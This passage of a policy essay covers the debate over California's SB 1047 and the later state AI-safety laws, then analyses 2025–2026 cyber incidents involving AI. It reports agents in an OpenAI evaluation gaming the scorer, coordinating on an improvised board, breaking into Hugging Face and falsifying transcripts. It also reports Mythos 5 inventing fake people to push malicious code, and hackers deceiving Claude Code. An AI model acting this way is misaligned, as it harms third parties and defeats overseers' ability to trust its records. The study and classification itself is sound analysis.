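Anyone could read the bill's autonomy clause, and Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that he expected biological misuse before dangerous autonomy, so it would be unfair to call the talk of weapons a disguise. But the emphasis on weapons had a drawback, because people who hear that a bill is about terrorists naturally ask why the state doesn't simply punish terrorists, and the bill's opponents raised that question.

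### The opponents' letter and the research it cited

Eight organisations made this argument in a joint letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published the text in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), dated 27 August. The other signatories were the Bay Area Council, the Chamber of Progress, the Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. The Chamber of Progress announced the letter a day later in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024).

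The signatories mainly objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". They held that laws against bad actors could deal with any misuse of AI. They also called the harms theoretical, since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties.

Punishing the misuser is a reasonable answer to fraud or deepfakes, where most offenders want to stay out of prison and courts can compensate victims. It is a weaker answer to the weapons clause, because someone planning a mass killing may expect to die in it or may live beyond the reach of American courts, and a conviction comes after the deaths. It does not address the part of the autonomy clause that covers a model acting unprompted, because there is no misuser to punish. A court could still punish the developer, but the signatories opposed that kind of responsibility.

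The signatories were right that no such attack had happened. That is good evidence that the danger had not yet arrived, but the bill set rules for future models.

To support the claim that the harms were theoretical, the signatories quoted the weapons clause and cited research that, they said, found that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and so pose no existential threat. The quotation comes from a University of Bath press release, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024). In thousands of experiments, researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt gave models tasks they had not seen before. They found that memory, skill with language and *in-context learning* (picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt) could explain the models' apparent new abilities. They concluded that a model won't master new skills without explicit instruction.

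This research is not evidence against the weapons clause. A model that only follows instructions is still useful to someone who explicitly instructs it to help make a pathogen. The researchers said that people could misuse the technology, although their examples were fake news and fraud. One of them, Iryna Gurevych, said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all". But her colleague Harish Tayyar Madabushi agreed with the signatories about policy and thought it premature to regulate on the basis of perceived existential threats.

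The signatories could have made a better argument from the same research. If models only recombine their training data, they may give an attacker little information that isn't already public, and the bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. But this argument depends on how much a model helps a would-be attacker, which the Bath and Darmstadt team didn't test. The two 2024 studies of mock biological attacks are much better evidence on that point. They found that language models gave planners no significant advantage over the internet.

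The research was, however, relevant to the autonomy clause, which the letter doesn't quote. If models can't plan or acquire abilities on their own, there is less reason to fear they will commit crimes unprompted. That was a respectable argument in 2024, and the University of Bath's *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity* restated it in February 2025. It has since become much weaker. The press release called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and said complex reasoning was highly unlikely, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test and broke into Hugging Face.

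The opponents' strongest argument was that no developer can fully control how customers use a model, an objection the signatories quoted from eight members of California's congressional delegation. The bill asked for reasonable care, not complete control. But it also left the original developer responsible for versions that other people had modified cheaply. Someone else became the developer only if they spent more than $10 million on retraining the model and passed a computing threshold.

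The Assembly committee's analysts also weren't sure that a developer could guarantee a model's safety when others could retrain it so easily. OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour began to change after further training on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures. Legislators later softened the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", but the difficulty remained for companies that publish their models' weights.

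### Who supported the bill and who opposed it

The bill had three sponsors with different aims. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund wanted precautions against catastrophe. Encode Justice spoke for young people worried about AI. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group, wanted CalCompute, which people could support without having an opinion about rogue AI. CalCompute was a proposed public computing cluster that would let academics and start-ups work on AI without depending on the largest companies.

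The coalition grew well beyond the sponsors. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces their final list of supporters. It includes more than 70 academics, among them Hinton and Bengio, and more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, some of which opposed the bill. It also includes the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), the Iron Workers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, more than 180 artists, the National Organization for Women and a parents' group. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, also supported the bill.

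The actors' union was in dispute with AI companies over copies of performers' voices and likenesses, which SB 1047 did nothing to prevent. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, said that some of the actors who backed the bill dismissed the possibility of catastrophe and liked any bill that would hurt AI. Ball opposed SB 1047, but the union's interests make his account plausible for some of these actors.

Kohler lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents of SB 1047, along with a range of trade associations. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran a loud public campaign against the bill. Free-market groups joined early. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), from June, has signatories from the Abundance Institute, the American Consumer Institute and the lobbying arm of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative network. In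 August, trade associations told Newsom in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would weaken national security, although supporters had cited national security as a reason to pass it.

OpenAI also invoked national security, but to argue that the federal government should handle such risks. In making that objection, OpenAI accepted that people might use AI to make weapons and disputed only which government should act. Anthropic gave the bill guarded support after legislators accepted some of its amendments. Three of the largest AI companies fought the bill, which undermines the accusation that large companies wanted it in order to crush smaller competitors.

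Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher at Stanford University who was reportedly building a start-up, objected on behalf of open-source developers and academics. She argued that few people would build on a model that its original developer might have to switch off. The final text addressed this objection by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. The same limit weakened the bill as a defence against loss of control, because a model that had copied itself onto someone else's computers would be out of its developer's reach. The bill partly made up for this by requiring owners of large computing clusters to be able to cut off their customers.

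Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, also opposed the bill. Lofgren thought the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support the bill's requirements, and wanted legislators to deal with demonstrable risks such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Her objection repeated the dispute over whether to focus on present harms or long-term risk. Wiener replied that other bills addressed many of the problems she named.

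### The votes and the veto

The state Senate first passed the bill in May, 32 to 1. Opposition grew over a summer of lobbying and amendments. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve and agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He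 wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

Newsom's objection that the bill covered only the largest models has some merit against the weapons clause, since a small model trained on biological data might help someone make a pathogen. It is weaker against the autonomy clause if only the most capable general-purpose models can carry out long plans unsupervised. In either case the objection supports a broader law, which few of the bill's opponents wanted, while his other concern, that regulation might hold back innovation, supports a narrower one.

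His preference for regulating high-risk settings suits hospitals and banks, where officials know in advance what an AI system is for, but it doesn't suit either of the dangers the bill covers. A terrorist can ask questions of a general-purpose chatbot that nobody has classified as high-risk, and an AI agent can leave the setting its owners chose.

Newsom promised "severe consequences for bad actors" and pointed to more than a dozen AI bills he had signed in the previous month. He did not mention that a model might act against its developer's wishes.

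### Three laws with one definition

After the veto, some supporters discussed a much broader bill that would address both catastrophic risk and the concerns of unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation. Ball advised them to break SB 1047 into smaller parts instead, such as audits, transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. The state laws that followed look more like what he advised.

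Newsom had also asked a group of experts for recommendations, and one of its three leaders was Li, a leading critic of SB 1047. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes their report's conclusion that the evidence had grown both for the risk of novices making weapons and for "loss of control concerns".

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful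 human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

New York and Illinois adopted nearly the same wording. New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. Lawmakers then replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

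| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Mass casualties or, outside the weapons clause, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Weapons | Anyone's creation or use of a weapon | Expert-level help with creating or releasing a weapon |
| Cyberattacks | A model attacks infrastructure or gives precise instructions | A model attacks without meaningful human oversight |
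| Other crimes | Limited human oversight, many crimes | No meaningful human oversight; murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | No separate clause | Included |
| Other grave harms | Included | No such clause |

The later laws separate misuse from misalignment more clearly than SB 1047 did, although they put both under one heading. The weapons clause now mostly concerns misuse, because "expert-level help" implies a person receiving it. The clause on evading control explicitly covers misalignment. The middle clause, on models acting without supervision, still mixes the two, because such a model may be carrying out a criminal's orders or acting on its own.

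Under SB 1047's cyberattack clause, a model would have met the definition if a hacker had used its precise instructions to shut down a power grid. Under the newer wording, the model has to conduct the attack with no meaningful human oversight, so an attack by a hacker who closely supervises the model may not count. For cyberattacks, legislators kept the case that most resembles an AI acting alone and dropped the more familiar case of a criminal using a chatbot for help.

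The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. These laws therefore offer little to someone whose main fear is a government using AI against its own citizens, if that government acts legally.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version legislators advanced before final passage, adds provisions on models that resist control. Companies must describe how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight when they use it internally. They must report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. They must report loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody, might not qualify as a reportable loss of control. SB 1047's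 category of unrequested autonomous behaviour did not require an injury, but the incident had to increase the risk of a critical harm.

### Wider support for weaker duties

Support for these laws was broader than support for SB 1047. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists among SB 53's supporters Anthropic, the SEIU, the state's independent Little Hoover Commission and several groups worried about AI going rogue. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* records 59 Assembly votes for SB 53, compared with 48 for SB 1047. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for focusing on large models, but he signed SB 53, which used the same computing threshold.

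OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, also changed sides. The Daily Herald reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports that the bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Legislators had finished work on it by the end of May, so the Hugging Face break-in in July can't explain the margins.

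SB 1047 would have forbidden a company to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 imposes weaker duties. It mainly requires companies to publish how they assess and reduce such risks, and to report serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, complains that the law doesn't require companies to mitigate the catastrophic risks they find. A company could also test thoroughly whether its model helps people with weapons and do much less about loss of control, as long as it described its approach honestly.

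SB 53 explicitly named loss of control and still won more votes than SB 1047, so the language evidently didn't drive supporters away. This suggests that many opponents of SB 1047 objected more to its duties and penalties than to the concern about autonomous machines behind it, although the coalitions and the models had also changed by then.

The Illinois law complicates this explanation because it made the duties stricter again. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, which SB 1047 would also have required. Companies may have accepted audits because they preferred similar state laws to conflicting ones. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) presents the law as part of an effort to build a national standard state by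 state.

At the signing, Representative Daniel Didech, one of the bill's backers, compared AI to cars, electricity and air travel, which brought great benefits but also posed real risks until governments built safeguards. Like the extinction statement, the comparison doesn't specify how AI would cause harm. This vagueness did less damage by then because legislators had already listed the mechanisms in the law.

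### What state committees worried about

Most state officials who had studied AI wrote little about either danger. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) examined reports that AI committees in 18 states published between 2020 and 2025. They matched every risk in the reports to a category in the MIT repository of AI risks, compiled by Slattery and colleagues, and compared how often each category appeared in the reports and in the repository's sources.

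According to the paper's table, 16% of the committee reports mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research literature. The paper's text gives 13% for the reports, but the table is probably right, since three of the 18 reports would be just under 17% and no whole number of reports comes to 13%. None of the 18 mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, while 48% of the literature did.

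The committees did discuss more ordinary kinds of misuse. Half of the reports mentioned disinformation, surveillance or influence at scale, and 44% mentioned fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Bias and privacy also came up often. One would expect this from committees that mostly wanted to know how AI might help state government and the local economy. Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the repository deliberately collects works that catalogue AI risks. Counting mentions also doesn't show how seriously a committee took a risk.

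The sample includes reports from California and Illinois, dated 2023 and 2024. Neither mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, yet both states soon had laws about models that evade human control. In California, the concern about losing control came through Wiener, the sponsors of SB 1047 and the experts Newsom consulted after his veto. Illinois's legislators modelled much of their law on California's and New York's.

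## Hacking by AI with and without a human attacker

Laws in California, New York and Illinois use a single clause to cover cyberattacks that AI carries out unsupervised, whether a criminal started them or no one did. Between September 2025 and October 2026, AI systems played a part in four attacks that looked alike to outsiders. People ordered two of them, an espionage campaign and the Binance theft, but no one ordered the break-in at Hugging Face or the attack on a software project during a British government test.

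| Event | What people wanted | Who chose the victims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | To spy on companies and government agencies | People | A few successful intrusions among about 30 targets |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | To measure how well models hack inside a test | AI agents | Loss of credentials and some private data |
| UK AI Security Institute test, July 2026 | To measure how well models hack a simulated network | AI agents | No known harm |
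| Binance theft, October 2026 | To steal cryptocurrency | People | Loss of about $6.3 billion |

### A spying campaign with a few human decisions

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the attacks with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose the targets, built the system that ran the attacks, and hid their purpose from the model by telling it that it was helping a legitimate security firm test defences. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

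This campaign was misuse, however much of the work the model did, because people wanted the spying and picked the victims. Anthropic classified it that way too, writing in its summary that the team behind the full report investigates "real world cases of misuse". But the company also called the campaign "AI-orchestrated", which makes it sound as though the AI was in charge.

Almost all the public evidence about how independently the model acted comes from Anthropic, which can see only how people use its own models. The company admitted that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. It also corrected its first account of how fast the attack ran.

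Senator Chris Murphy responded on social media that "this is going to destroy us" unless regulating AI became a national priority. "This" could have meant spies using AI or AI itself. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating Murphy. They were arguing about whether to trust Anthropic's warning, and neither addressed whether the spies or the AI had been in control.

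Some accounts mention the human attackers. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) describes a "threat actor" that had used AI, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, records that "human operators used Claude Code agents". Others present the AI as the culprit. ForkLog's *Anthropic Unveils First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Operation* has a section headed "AI Agents as Cybercriminals", although the text under it describes people manipulating the model. The headline of Piracy Monitor's *Anthropic AI attacked by autonomous AI platform* presents the AI that the hackers used as the victim of another AI, although the article adds that a nation-state was reportedly behind the operation.

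In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein applies the language of runaway machines to misuse in general. He warns of technologies that "can evade human control" and divides this crisis into two parts: models that deceive people and try to go rogue, and malevolent people who use AI to make weapons. In the second case, however, the model is under the control of the people it helps. Readers would come away thinking that a terrorist's use of a chatbot is an example of AI escaping control, although Goldstein's proposals, such as common testing protocols and a shared research platform, could help with both dangers.

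### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face understandably made the opposite mistake at first. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into the company's computers. The company wrote of an "attacker" and did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its safeguards broken or on an open-weight model. It reported the break-in to law enforcement.

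Four days later, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the event as a shift from AI-assisted to AI-led hacking. The search for a person behind the agents was still under way, and the article went on to discuss cybercriminals, hackers working for states, and a ban on open-source models that the Trump administration was considering.

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Its staff had been running an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which a model must hack software and retrieve hidden data. They wanted the models to hack, but only inside the test, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI (2026) called the result "an unprecedented cyber incident". By late August, the company was describing it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) as misalignment, a "warning shot" in which agents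 took dangerous actions "that no human directed". An internal research model, never intended for release, had done most of the damage.

OpenAI also let in two outside investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

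Many of these agents had tasks that couldn't be solved. OpenAI found that no model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents worked out how to get the right answers by cheating. They wrongly expected the scoring program to also check how they had obtained the answers, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. The attack on Hugging Face therefore did not improve their test scores.

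The main dispute is over why the models attacked Hugging Face. In July, OpenAI wrote that they were looking for test solutions in Hugging Face's database. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answer keys. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop models that already have them. In both accounts, nobody ordered the attack, and harming Hugging Face was a means to another goal.

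The agents' written reasoning shows that the attack was, in Google DeepMind's terms, misalignment rather than a mistake. One agent noted that using Hugging Face's systems was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but that it served the goal. Another reasoned that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure and paused, until a third agent posted a message to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

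People at OpenAI also made mistakes. In late May, a team there noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. The managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand the significance of that finding, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's alarms detected the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made it public.

News coverage used the language of both misalignment and crime. In *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, Fatimah (2026) attributed the idea of a rogue model to OpenAI, although the company's statement doesn't contain the word "rogue". The article ended with the US government's fear that Anthropic's models would help "hackers and other bad actors", without noting that this was a concern about misuse rather than misalignment. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* collected other headlines, including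 one from ABC7 that OpenAI's technology had "acted on its own".

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called the same event "OpenAI's cyberattack against Hugging Face", which sounds as if OpenAI had ordered it, although the column later explains that the agents had broken out of a test. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* quotes the chief executive, Clement Delangue, calling it "the first autonomous agent cyber attack", which is clearer because it describes both the damage and the cause. Delangue asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build defences.

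In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that thousands of automated actions "do not make a rogue AI" and wants to separate what the models did from what the surrounding system permitted. This distinction usefully corrects headlines that leave out the company's disabled safeguards and missed warnings. But the argument goes too far if it implies that the models' behaviour was ordinary, because some agents carried on after noting that they were probably outside their task.

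Measures against human misuse also hindered Hugging Face's clean-up after the attack by a misaligned system. When the company asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, their filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. A ban on open models might therefore have made the clean-up harder. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it distributes open models, but the filters did block its requests.

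### A British test on the open internet

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month, while testing whether seven models could each find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

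In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The agents didn't escape, since AISI had deliberately given them internet access. It had also switched off the developers' filters. It hadn't told the agents not to deceive outsiders, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training would need that instruction. Some tasks were set up so badly that the agent believed no permitted solution existed. Bad setup can't fully explain the misbehavior, though, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

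It is hard to tell whether the model thought its victims were real, and in August AISI reported mixed evidence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then replayed the events in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks.

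These findings weaken the explanation that the model was merely confused. They do not show how often it would attack outside a test, because the replays were also simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that nothing in the scenario is real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepted much of this and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer Claude models behaved better. The models may have been trained better, or they may have detected that they were being tested, in which case the improvement might not carry over to real work. OpenAI's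 later model, by contrast, attacked more often than its predecessors in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026).

AISI classed the July incident as unintended action by agents rather than deliberate misuse. The press mostly kept that classification but used stronger words. AISI called the behaviour "unsanctioned", while Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*, wrote that models "went rogue". Out-Law News reported "unprompted" cyber attacks, and The Record wrote that the agent had acted without human instruction. Both descriptions are accurate about the choice of victims, but AISI had instructed the agent to hack something. By October, Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, was calling the same behaviour an "attack".

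The incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July are harder to classify. Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic later counted four such incidents and explained that the models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes this accidental access from AISI's test, where the access was deliberate. A model that believes such instructions and attacks a real company has made a mistake in DeepMind's sense. If it sees clear signs that the company is real and continues, the case looks more like misalignment.

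### The Binance theft and the November outages

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, in part by using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

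The tool belonged to Binance. In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that this was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. People can therefore dispute how much AI contributed to the theft, but the hackers clearly meant to steal the money, and the tool helped them do it.

The case still doesn't fit the usual picture of misuse, in which a criminal signs up for a chatbot and asks for help. Checks on Binance's staff might not have found anything wrong, because outsiders had taken over a tool meant for honest users. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that engineers usually call it a safety problem when a system misbehaves on innocent input, and a security problem when an attacker has supplied the input. By that convention, Binance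 had a security problem, and AISI's test revealed a safety problem. Rescorla warns that the boundary can blur. Rescorla's advice to owners of AI agents, which applies to both problems, is to assume that the agents will misbehave and to limit the damage they can do.

A few weeks later, many people suspected that AI had caused several outages, although there was no known attack. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. Microsoft denied that AI had caused its outage.

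AI may have contributed indirectly to the National Security Agency's outage. Organisations are hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and hurried repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to this kind of work. If that is right, the outage is closer to a structural harm than to misuse or misalignment, because more time to test the repairs might have prevented it, while arresting a hacker or retraining a model would not have.

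### What the classification changes in law

Investigators could look for people to charge after the espionage campaign and the Binance theft, but the Hugging Face break-in has no obvious defendant for a hacking charge. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the crime is to hack a website "knowingly", and that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Some of the agents recognised that they lacked permission, but prosecutors can't charge a model, and it is unclear whether a court would treat a model's reasoning as OpenAI's knowledge.

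On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). This allegation depends on what the company should have expected and what precautions it took, not on whether anyone there wanted the attack.

OpenAI's description of the event could therefore help it in one kind of case and hurt it in another. Saying that no human directed the agents is a good defence against a hacking charge but a much weaker one against a complaint about safeguards, especially since OpenAI itself wrote that capable agents can do such things "without proper safeguards". Calling the event "unprecedented" is a better defence against that complaint, because something that has never happened is harder to foresee. But OpenAI's staff had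 seen agents reach the internet in May, and the company acknowledges that AI systems have long found unintended ways to score well on tests.

When a criminal misuses a model, its developer can point to someone who chose to cause the harm. The developer may still be liable if the crime was easy to foresee, but it shares the blame with the criminal. In AISI's test, blame could fall on Anthropic, which trained the model, and on AISI, which connected it to the internet and removed its filters, but neither organisation wanted the attack.

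The Hugging Face break-in fits the new state laws' clause on models that evade control, but it did far less harm than the laws require. The Binance theft was large enough, but it would count only if a frontier model had stolen unsupervised or evaded control. Lawyers could argue over whether a tool has evaded its user's control when other people have hijacked it.

In Europe the dispute is about when the law begins to apply. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reports that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) describes the Commission's earlier questions about how the companies contain and test their models. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the market and fine its provider up to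 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the tests. The exemption applies to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI can point out that the model mainly responsible was never meant for sale and that nobody planned to test it on Hugging Face. The Commission can reply that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part, and that the test still ended up on other people's computers.

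The exemption makes most sense for misuse by customers, who can't misuse a model until they have access to it, but a misaligned model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. If the lawyers are right, the act's powers over general-purpose models would not cover much of the period in which OpenAI's agents did damage.

### Whether investigators can still tell the difference

The break-in at Hugging Face supports Richard Ngo's point that an agent's actions look much the same whether or not a person thought of them. Hugging Face had records of more than 17,000 events and still couldn't tell whether the agents belonged to a criminal or an AI laboratory. Fatimah reports that Delangue suspected a leading AI company because the agents were so sophisticated. However, sophistication is evidence about who built the model rather than who gave the orders.

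Investigators still found the answer quickly once they had the right records. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in within a day of noticing suspicious activity on its own network. In the espionage campaign, people made only a handful of decisions, but they chose the victims. The share of the work an AI does is therefore a poor guide to whether an attack is misuse. Who chose the target and whether anyone told the system to attack it are better guides.

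Those answers depend on records that only the developer may have. Anthropic could trace the spies because they were using its servers. If they had run the same agents on a downloaded model, no company would have logged their instructions, and investigators would have had to find the spies' own computers. This may be why the first guesses about Hugging Face were so wrong.

The records may also become less reliable. The agents at OpenAI looked for ways to edit their own transcripts in case the scoring program read them. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified commands, all on a small scale. They spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools they call "often-unreliable", and gave the company the right to remove confidential information from their report. They are confident in their main conclusions, but a less cooperative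 company could have left the public with only its own account of what happened.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents routinely and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones. The investigators would try to determine the agents' motives and how training produced those motives. Lawmakers in Washington were citing the summer's incidents by September, before AISI had published its findings on Mythos 5's reasoning.

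Ngo's argument would be stronger if someone told an agent to make money by any means and the agent picked its own victims and crimes, which didn't happen in any of these four cases. Investigators could still find the person who gave the instruction. A court would then have to decide how much of what the agent did that person had intended, and the developer would have to explain why the model did the rest.

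## The warnings of September 2026 and Washington's response

The danger of AI escaping control became a national political issue in the second week of September 2026. Within five days, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over fears that nobody might be able to control AI, the company published a report on people who had misused its models, and its chief executive called for slower development. The report was about misuse and the other two events were about loss of control, but many people took all three as a single warning.

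### Five days in September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that reprinted much of the post, counted more than 150 million views.

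Coxon feared AI systems that act on their own. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks* (2026) quotes him imagining future systems with much greater abilities and "the same independent volition" as today's.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, and he gave his personal opinion that the chance was above 10% within a decade. TheWrap also quotes his qualification that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, for which Anthropic had no alignment plan yet. Coxon's and Hubinger's posts are good evidence of what people inside the laboratories believe, but weaker evidence that the belief is true.

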